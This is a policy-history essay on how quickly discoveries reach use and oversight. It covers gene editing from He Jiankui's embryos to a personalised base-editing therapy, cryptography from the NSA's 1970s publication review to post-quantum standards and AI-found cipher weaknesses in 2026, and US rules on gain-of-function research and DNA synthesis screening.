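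The four things that had helped the pause of 1974 were also missing. Thousands of laboratories were using CRISPR by 2018, and the method was cheap and fairly easy. According to Chinese investigators, he raised his own money, so no funding agency could threaten to cut him off. He also didn't need a factory or years of development, because using the method meant producing a birth. The investigators also found that he had forged the ethical approval.

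The lack of time was arguably to blame. The norm was only three years old, the summit's conditions were vague, and opinion was still changing. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight, and He cited that report in his own defence. China did not make it a crime to implant edited embryos until 2021.

Weak enforcement explains He Jiankui's experiment better than a lack of discussion does. He worked in secret because he knew that others would object. Another ten years of discussion might have produced a clearer rule, but he had already evaded a clear one that was fifteen years old. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them. None of them alerted the public or the authorities in time, and nobody had told them whom to call.

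A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. In an earlier case, in 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) lists these attempts as the first gene-transfer experiments on people. NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. Such penalties may deter others, but neither scientist was stopped beforehand. The fertility clinic was probably the best place to stop He, because he needed doctors and embryologists to produce a pregnancy, and a regulator can inspect clinics much more easily than it can trace every order for a piece of RNA.

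This irresponsible use came 77 months after the CRISPR paper. Britain approved the first CRISPR medicine, a treatment for inherited blood disorders, after 137 months, in November 2023. He Jiankui took little more than half as long, largely because he skipped the trials and reviews that the medicine's makers had to complete.

### A treatment for one child

An American case shows that a legitimate use can also move quickly. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia from the body. Ammonia damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. Doctors led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru in Philadelphia designed a treatment for his particular mutation. They used base editing, a technique derived from CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, and delivered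 the editor to the liver in tiny fat particles. KJ received the first dose in February 2025, about six months after the diagnosis.

Review sped up along with the design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has 30 days to object to a proposed trial in people. It cleared this one in about a week, under a procedure for giving an unapproved treatment to a single patient with few other options. That procedure was decades old, and the doctors had discussed the plan with the agency before applying.

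Much of the testing took place while partner companies were still preparing the drug. The team tried the editor in cells and in mice carrying KJ's mutation, looked for unwanted edits elsewhere in the DNA, and tested safety in monkeys. They gave KJ a very low first dose and raised it only after he tolerated it. By May he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines, though it was too early to call him cured.

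Some steps were missing. Nobody ran a comparative trial, because there was only one patient with that mutation to treat, and nobody could know the long-term effects. The child who bore those risks otherwise faced death or a liver transplant, and his children would not inherit the change. Taking the same risks with a healthy embryo would be much harder to defend. Gene editing can still go badly wrong in patients. Fierce Biotech reported in November 2026 that Chinese authorities had dismissed two researchers over a child's death in a gene-editing study.

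The six months were the time it took to adapt a known tool to a new target, not the time from discovery to use. In 2017, more than seven years before KJ's first dose, researchers published the type of base editor he received. His doctors had also been practising on related liver diseases. Reviewers could move quickly because they already understood most of the parts and could concentrate on the new one.

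A discovery can therefore reach use quickly and still get a real review when its developers want approval, the procedure already exists and most of the technology is familiar. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such individual treatments that could rely on results from a handful of consecutive patients. Part of the checking would move to after the first sale, because companies would have to keep collecting evidence on safety and effectiveness.

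## Cryptography, 1975 to 2026: security review and standards

Unlike a gene-editing treatment, a new encryption method needs no regulator's approval and no factory. A competent programmer can build it once it is in print, so a government that wants to keep it from other countries has to act before publication. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to do that but settled for a voluntary review of papers, which ran smoothly while the field was tiny. Public standards have since become the main safeguard in cryptography, and the latest ones have taken decades to develop and install.

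A better code protects a bank, but it can also hide an enemy's orders. A new way of breaking codes helps designers discard weak ones, but it also helps thieves read whatever still relies on them. In the 1970s the NSA worried mostly about better codes, whereas the disputes of 2026 have been about new ways of breaking codes.

### Encryption without a shared secret

Two people who wanted to write in code once had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this. Each person has a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

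In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a practical version, RSA, out of prime numbers. In a toy example with the primes 3 and 11, the owner publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, somebody raises it to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4³ mod 33 = 31

The owner's private exponent is 7, which reverses the step:

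31⁷ mod 33 = 4

To find the 7, the owner subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 20. The owner then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. Real keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and no published method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a useful time.

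### The attempt to stop publication

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on it. Meyer warned that publishing articles on encryption might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

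Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but added that it could not go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). On 10 October, Hellman presented two graduate students' papers himself because a long court case would have been harder on them. Nobody prosecuted him. The ideas were already public. Diffie and Hellman's paper was a year old, *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

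The NSA had missed an earlier chance when it reviewed and approved the grant proposal under which Rivest developed RSA. According to an internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Hellman had asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Officials had faced a similar dilemma in 1945, when they could not mark the secrets in the Pennsylvania group's book without confirming them.

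The government could also restrict disclosure through invention secrecy orders. As the House Committee on Government Operations explained in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Patent Office shows private patent applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Office must issue an order and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958, and no court had ever examined whether one was justified.

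In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught computer science there. Six months later he received a secrecy order that gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October. The committee saw that such orders gave private inventors a perverse choice. They could publish their work and lose ownership, or apply for a patent and risk confiscation. Publishing would reveal what the orders were meant to keep secret.

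Grant conditions reached further into basic research. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but made the decisions itself. In the summer of 1980 Inman warned NSF that publishing the results of work proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously damage national security, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. NSF gave him a grant that December, with the clause that let officials hold back a worrying result for up to sixty days. Wallerstein reports that MIT objected to the wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on new wording.

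The sixty-day clause limited how long officials could take to decide, but the researcher first had to notice the danger. A mathematician without a security clearance had to judge whether a result might need classifying, with no way of knowing what was already secret.

### The voluntary review

An NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried for a law along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, which the agency's own history calls "dead on arrival". In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected a compulsory system, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. The plan they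 published in 1981 had these steps:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which topics it wants to see.
2. Authors working on those topics send their manuscripts to the NSA when they send them to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returns each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays that it proposes, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
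5. The author and the journal decide for themselves whether to comply.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

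By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found a security problem in two, and in both cases the agency and the authors reached a solution that satisfied everyone. Wallerstein attributes this largely to the nature of the field, which had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography every day and could judge what a result meant. Papers that threatened its work were also rare.

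The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field. It also disliked that a journal's referees would have the manuscript at the same time as the agency. Hellman thought that researchers under pressure not to publish would give a hundred talks first.

Accounts differ on how long the review lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The review probably remained formally in place after most authors had stopped using it.

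The review's good record is weak evidence that it protected anything. Inman later said foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption far more slowly than he had expected, so a paper the review missed would have done little damage for years. He also changed his mind about the main danger. After design data for the F-35 fighter was stolen, he said he would now be more interested in how soon researchers could get good encryption to American companies.

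### The same review at a hundred times the volume

The table assumes 10,000 papers a year, a hundred times the upper limit of Wallerstein's estimate, and keeps the early rate of two problem papers in 46. For illustration only, it also assumes that a first reading takes two working days, that reviewers work 220 days a year, that each paper spends sixty days under review, and that reviewers miss one problem paper in twenty.

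| | 100 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Problem papers | 4 | 435 |
| Papers under review at any moment | 16 | 1,640 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 1 | 91 |
| Problem papers overlooked | one every five years or so | 22 a year |

An agency could hire 91 reviewers, although finding that many good cryptographers would be hard. It could do much less about the papers they miss. With 100 papers a year, reviewers might miss a serious one once in several years, but with 10,000 they would miss one about twice a month. To return to the old rate, they would have to become a hundred times more accurate.

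Two days would also be far too little for a difficult result. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of a standard cipher. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had devised the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). If every paper took that much checking, 10,000 a year would occupy about 1,700 people. Reviewers could use AI for the first reading, but Matthew Green, a cryptographer who blogs at Cryptography Engineering, warns in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. He expects human checking to remain the bottleneck for all but the most clear-cut attacks.

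The field is already well on the way to such volumes. Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), posted around the end of July, was number 1,593 for the year on the field's main preprint archive. That pace gives about 2,800 papers a year, nearly thirty times the old limit, from authors all over the world who have no obligation to the NSA.

### Setting a standard

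The NSA had more success with technical standards. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a cipher developed by IBM as the Data Encryption Standard. Companies preferred to build what the government had approved, so one decision could set the strength of encryption across banking. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find. But the NSA's other suggestions appear to have strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

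By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products. When it announced that it would stop endorsing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after 1988, banks objected to the cost of new equipment, and NIST renewed the standard in 1988 and again in 1993. NIST did not publish its replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), until 2001.

Replacing RSA is a much larger job. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly, which would break RSA. His method would also break elliptic curve cryptography, which serves the same purposes as RSA with shorter keys and protects most web connections and cryptocurrencies. No computer can yet run the method on keys as large as those in use, so the gap between its discovery and its first harmful use is at least 32 years.

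| Year | Step | Years since Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor publishes the algorithm | 0 |
| 2016 | NIST calls for quantum-safe methods | 22 |
| 2022 | NIST chooses the first winners and asks for more signature schemes | 28 |
| 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards | 30 |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own migration | 35 |
| 2035 | The US government's goal, set in 2022 | 41 |

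Between 2016 and 2024, researchers around the world tried to break one another's proposals for the new standards. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Two of the three standards published in 2024, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker would have to solve problems such as finding the shortest step from one point to another. Nobody has found a fast way to solve these problems, even with a quantum computer.

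### Why the deadline comes before the threat

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a quantum computer becomes available. New encryption does nothing for a message that somebody has already copied. Suppose that such a computer arrives in year *T*, that messages have to stay secret for *s* years, and that replacing the old encryption takes *p* years. The latest safe year to start is

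*T* − *s* − *p*

If the computer arrives in 2040, the messages must stay secret for ten years, and the replacement takes eight years, then the work should have started in 2022 and must finish by 2030. If the computer arrives in 2035, the work must finish by 2025, one year after NIST published its standards. The secrecy period shortens the time available for the replacement.

Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can use a future computer to forge a signature in the past. But some devices carry verification keys that their owners cannot change, and cryptographic equipment can stay in service for decades. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030, and that some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War.

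Websites can reduce the risk during the change by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. This also protects them if somebody finds a flaw in the new mathematics, which people have studied for less time.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues from Google and several partners, announced a quantum attack on the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. The attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is about a twentieth of an earlier estimate. A fast machine that had done part of the calculation beforehand could find a private key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could intercept one in progress.

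The team published how much quantum computing the attack would need but withheld the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that carry it out. They wanted to show defenders how urgent the danger was without helping attackers. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also consulted the US government. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can tell the maker privately and publish after a few months, but elliptic-curve cryptography has no single maker, and replacing it will take years.

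Other scientists would normally have had to take such an estimate on trust. The team instead supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They proved that they had a circuit of a stated size for adding points on the curve, the most expensive step, which the full attack repeats 28 times. The proof worked in four stages:

1. The team published a hash of the secret circuit, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if they changed anything.
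2. A program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so the team could not pick easy ones.
3. The program ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and operations.
4. Special software produced a short certificate that the program had run honestly and that the circuit had passed. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

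A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing all the tests. Shor's algorithm can tolerate errors on that scale, so the team did not have to prove that the circuit was perfect.

The security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a proof of a circuit that needed impossibly few resources. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google fixed the program and that Google's scientific claims still stood.

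The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published his own circuits in full on 1 June. Ivezic (2026) compares the two sets of circuits in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Logical qubits are the error-corrected units that a program uses, each made of many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine the running time. The figures are for one point addition.

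| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who had found the more efficient method at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he admits that the team expected the secret to come out within the year because an earlier Google paper had already explained the key multiplication technique. He now thinks such work should be open, because announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, confirms that an answer exists, and shows criminals and spies whom to threaten.

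The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 avoided the first of these difficulties by not announcing their results at all. But defenders need to know how close an attack is, and total silence would have kept that from them too. The proof gave them a reliable estimate two months before they could see the circuits, and the early disclosure probably did no harm, since nobody had a computer that could run the attack. Two months helps little with a migration that takes years, though, so it is hard to see what defenders gained from the secrecy.

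### Code-breaking in 2026

RSA's designers and their successors have long published challenge numbers to test how large a key people can factor. The record had been 250 digits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored a number of 260 digits, or 862 bits. According to *New RSA number factored*, on John D. Cook's blog, an RSA key of that length is about as hard to break as a 74-bit key in a cipher such as AES. Scientific American notes that the number is far smaller than those in modern use.

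NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, so anyone who followed the standard had stopped using even that larger size more than twelve years before Lu's result. Keys of 2,048 bits remain far harder to factor.

AI has begun to find new weaknesses in cryptographic schemes themselves. HAWK is a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it and eight other candidates reached the third round (NIST, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security, but nobody had found a usable one. Claude Mythos Preview found one and developed the attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised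 it was not an expert on lattices.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a single large server. The versions intended for real use were still impractical to break, and designers could restore their strength by doubling the key size. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce, so Green thought it very unlikely to become a standard.

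Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published it in July. No product used the scheme, so nobody had to replace anything. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher had drafted a different, weaker attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 eleven days before Anthropic published, so keeping the weakness secret would have gained little.

Green calls this a very good time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since so many new schemes are still under evaluation. His argument is persuasive for schemes that are not yet standards. It also suggests that evaluation need not take as long as it has. NIST gave cryptographers years because expert attention was scarce, and a scheme that survived those years had probably withstood a good deal of scrutiny. If models can supply much of that attention in weeks, the effort spent attacking a scheme will be better evidence of its security than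 the number of years it has survived. Installing a finished standard in billions of devices will not speed up as much.

AI has also made progress against the adopted lattice standards, though so far only in theory. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers produced with an unreleased version of Claude. They include a quantum algorithm that solves the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses (Faisal, *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, 2026). The computer-checked proofs cover 132 main theorems. A cryptographer at MIT said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth" (Inquisitr, *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption*, 2026).

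Within days, the NSA issued a more urgent warning, telling operators of national security systems to move to quantum-safe encryption faster because of recent discoveries by AI companies, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's quantum-safe standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and did not say which algorithms were at risk or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

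Organisations brought their migration dates forward by years. Both companies plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027. The internet company Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, and Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic curve key in website certificates on 15 March 2027. These organisations can move quickly because NIST had finished its standards in 2024 and engineers had already begun to install them. If the warning had come in 2016, there would have been no finished standards to switch to.

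It is unclear how long the new secrecy will last. Unlike Google, the two companies haven't announced what resources an attack would need, so outsiders have less information to guide them. But two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, and others with strong models may well find them too. Smaller organisations that cannot convert by mid-2027 are relying on others making those discoveries late or keeping them secret.

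## Pathogen research and synthetic DNA, 2001 to 2026

Someone who wants to misuse a finding about a virus still needs a laboratory, the right materials and the skill to work with them, whereas a programmer can use a new code-breaking method with little more than a computer. These obstacles have given governments time to respond, and the United States has taken a long time. It has issued five policies on risky pathogen research since the anthrax letters of 2001, each after some alarm, but it did not issue rules under which a government agency will test the screening of DNA orders until November 2026. Researchers have begun to measure whether AI can help a beginner overcome the same obstacles.

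### From the anthrax letters to the H5N1 dispute

Three events within about eighteen months made American officials worry about biology. In early 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. That September and October somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. In July 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

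*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review beforehand, such as making a vaccine useless or helping a germ to spread. Fink's committee wanted local committees, which already checked recombinant DNA work under the rules that followed Asilomar, to conduct these reviews with advice from a national board. The government announced the board in 2004. The board proposed an oversight system in 2007, but officials took almost five more years to adopt one.

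By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed between people. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar. Both teams had NIH funding and had submitted papers to leading journals.

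The advisory board had no power to stop publication. In December it recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals waited while officials tried to set up a way to share the details with scientists and health agencies that had a good reason to see them, but nothing was ready in time. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board changed its mind, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by late June, nine months after Fouchier's talk.

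The review started after the experiments were over and the teams had already talked about them, so the only question left was how much to print. Gregory Breit's committee had also lacked legal powers in 1940, but the physicists whose papers it reviewed wanted to keep results from Germany. The flu researchers thought health agencies needed their results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

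In January 2012, thirty-nine flu scientists agreed to a 60-day moratorium, which ended up lasting a year. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research in the life sciences. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A second policy, issued in September 2014 and effective a year later, gave universities similar duties.

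### Halting research and allowing it again

In June 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax. A few weeks later, staff clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. Both accidents strengthened the argument that even the best laboratories make mistakes, though neither involved gain-of-function research. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one at a time.

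COVID-19 and the unsettled dispute over whether it came from a laboratory renewed attention to the oversight of pathogen research. In February 2022 the US government asked its advisory board to re-examine the rules, and in May 2024 it issued a policy that combined the separate reviews of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before, and NIH withdrew its own instructions on the policy two days later. Universities had already written plans and procedures for it.

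Agencies quickly carried out the restrictions in the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). On 7 May NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June it gave institutions twelve days to review all their federally funded projects and report any that qualified (Elliott, 2025). The replacement rules took far longer. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new research policy and 90 days to write a new policy on screening DNA orders.

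| | Research policy | Screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the order | 2 September 2025 | 3 August 2025 |
| Date of release | 28 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Days late | 329 | 459 |
| Last main requirement due | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Months from order to that date | 20 | 29 |

Under the 2026 research policy, suspended projects also have to wait until their agency has issued its guidance and the new reviewers are in place.

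The next table shows the whole series. The 2025 order responded to older concerns, so the delays counted from it are minimums.

| Trigger | Response | In force | Months from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | First federal policy on dual-use research | March 2012 | 126 |
| Fouchier's talk, September 2011 | The same policy | March 2012 | 6 |
| Fouchier's talk, September 2011 | Duties for universities | September 2015 | 48 |
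| Laboratory accidents, June 2014 | Funding pause | October 2014 | 4 |
| Laboratory accidents, June 2014 | Case-by-case review of enhanced pathogens | December 2017 | 42 |
| New look at the rules, February 2022 | 2024 policy | Due May 2025, but replaced | 39 |
| Executive order, May 2025 | 2026 research policy | Due January 2027 | 20 |
| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | Voluntary screening guidance | October 2010 | 99 |
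| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | Verified screening for federally funded buyers | Due October 2027 | 303 |

The first policy took six months or more than ten years, depending on which warning one counts from. Officials clearly moved faster because of the H5N1 dispute, but they also had the board's 2007 proposal to work from. The funding pause was quick because the government only had to stop paying. Before research could resume, officials had to agree on which experiments were too dangerous, who should judge them and what to do about borderline cases, which took years both times.

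No known attack since 2001 has used a result from this kind of research, so the delays have not yet led to any known deaths from deliberate misuse. That is weak evidence that the next delay will be as harmless.

### What the 2026 research policy requires

The United States Government's policy (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy bans research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of such an outcome, if the result could seriously damage society. The government also won't pay for life-science research in countries of concern.

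Work that might reach one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can still fund it after a review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing, before applying, whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that nothing dangerous results.
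4. A single national body, independent of the funding agency, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation. It has 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases.
5. During the research, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. If it turns dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work was harmless. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

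The duty to stop and report would have helped in 2011, when the national board saw the ferret results only once the papers were nearly ready to print. Under the new policy, researchers must report a surprising result to the funder the next day. The policy relies on the researcher to recognise the discovery, though nobody has to predict it. Recognition was also the difficulty with the National Science Foundation's cryptography grants.

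Risky research will be harder to recognise if scientists cannot tell what the policy covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports experts' concern that the country will be less ready for the next outbreak. The policy does allow work on essential medical products and on defences against biological weapons, so its effect depends heavily on how agencies interpret it. Their guidance for institutions was due in mid-November.

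Dropping the old list of pathogens inevitably made the policy somewhat vaguer. To limit the guesswork, the policy directs scientists to consider outcomes that experts would think reasonably likely and to ignore those that are possible but highly improbable. Two committees could still easily disagree about the same experiment.

The more serious gap is in coverage. The policy applies through federal funding, so a company or foundation that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. Universities with federal grants must report risky work that others pay for, but they don't have to stop it. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research by 1 November 2025. Almost nine months after that date, the new policy assigned the question to a working group and acknowledged that a full ban would need a new law.

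Officials also exempted purely computational research, except work that involves a country or organisation of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, and the policy applies once somebody proposes to make it. This is sensible as long as making the agent is much harder than designing it.

### A ban on mirror life

Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things use almost entirely the left-handed ones, while their DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have both the other way round. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the worry that immune systems would fail to detect such an organism and that it could spread if it escaped.

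In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, warned about it in *Science*. They thought the capability was at least ten years away. Nineteen months later, a footnote in the 2026 policy listed creating mirror organisms among the things the government will not fund.

If the scientists' estimate is right, the rule has come most of a decade before it is needed. It was also easy to make, because no company sells mirror organisms, no army relies on them and no patient is waiting for one. Individual mirror molecules have medical promise because they are more stable in the body and less likely to provoke an immune reaction, but researchers can still develop them under a ban on organisms. The weakness is again that the rule covers only federally funded work. A private laboratory or another country could still go ahead, so the scientists' agreement among themselves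 probably matters more at present than the rule.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Synthesis screening means the seller checks who is buying and what sequence they ordered.

Private companies began screening synthetic DNA before the US government recommended it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps that started with the synthetic poliovirus of 2002. By the middle of that decade, suppliers could use screening software voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services issued its first recommendations, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in 2010, eight years after the poliovirus work. In 2023 the department extended its advice to everyone who uses or passes on synthetic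 DNA.

The US government first tied screening to research money in April 2024. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded scientists could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives 26 April 2025 as the starting date for buyers. The executive order to rewrite the framework came nine days later, on 5 May.

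The November 2026 policy keeps the link to funding but no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems, partly by trying to defeat them. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). An approved supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with a tested system. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

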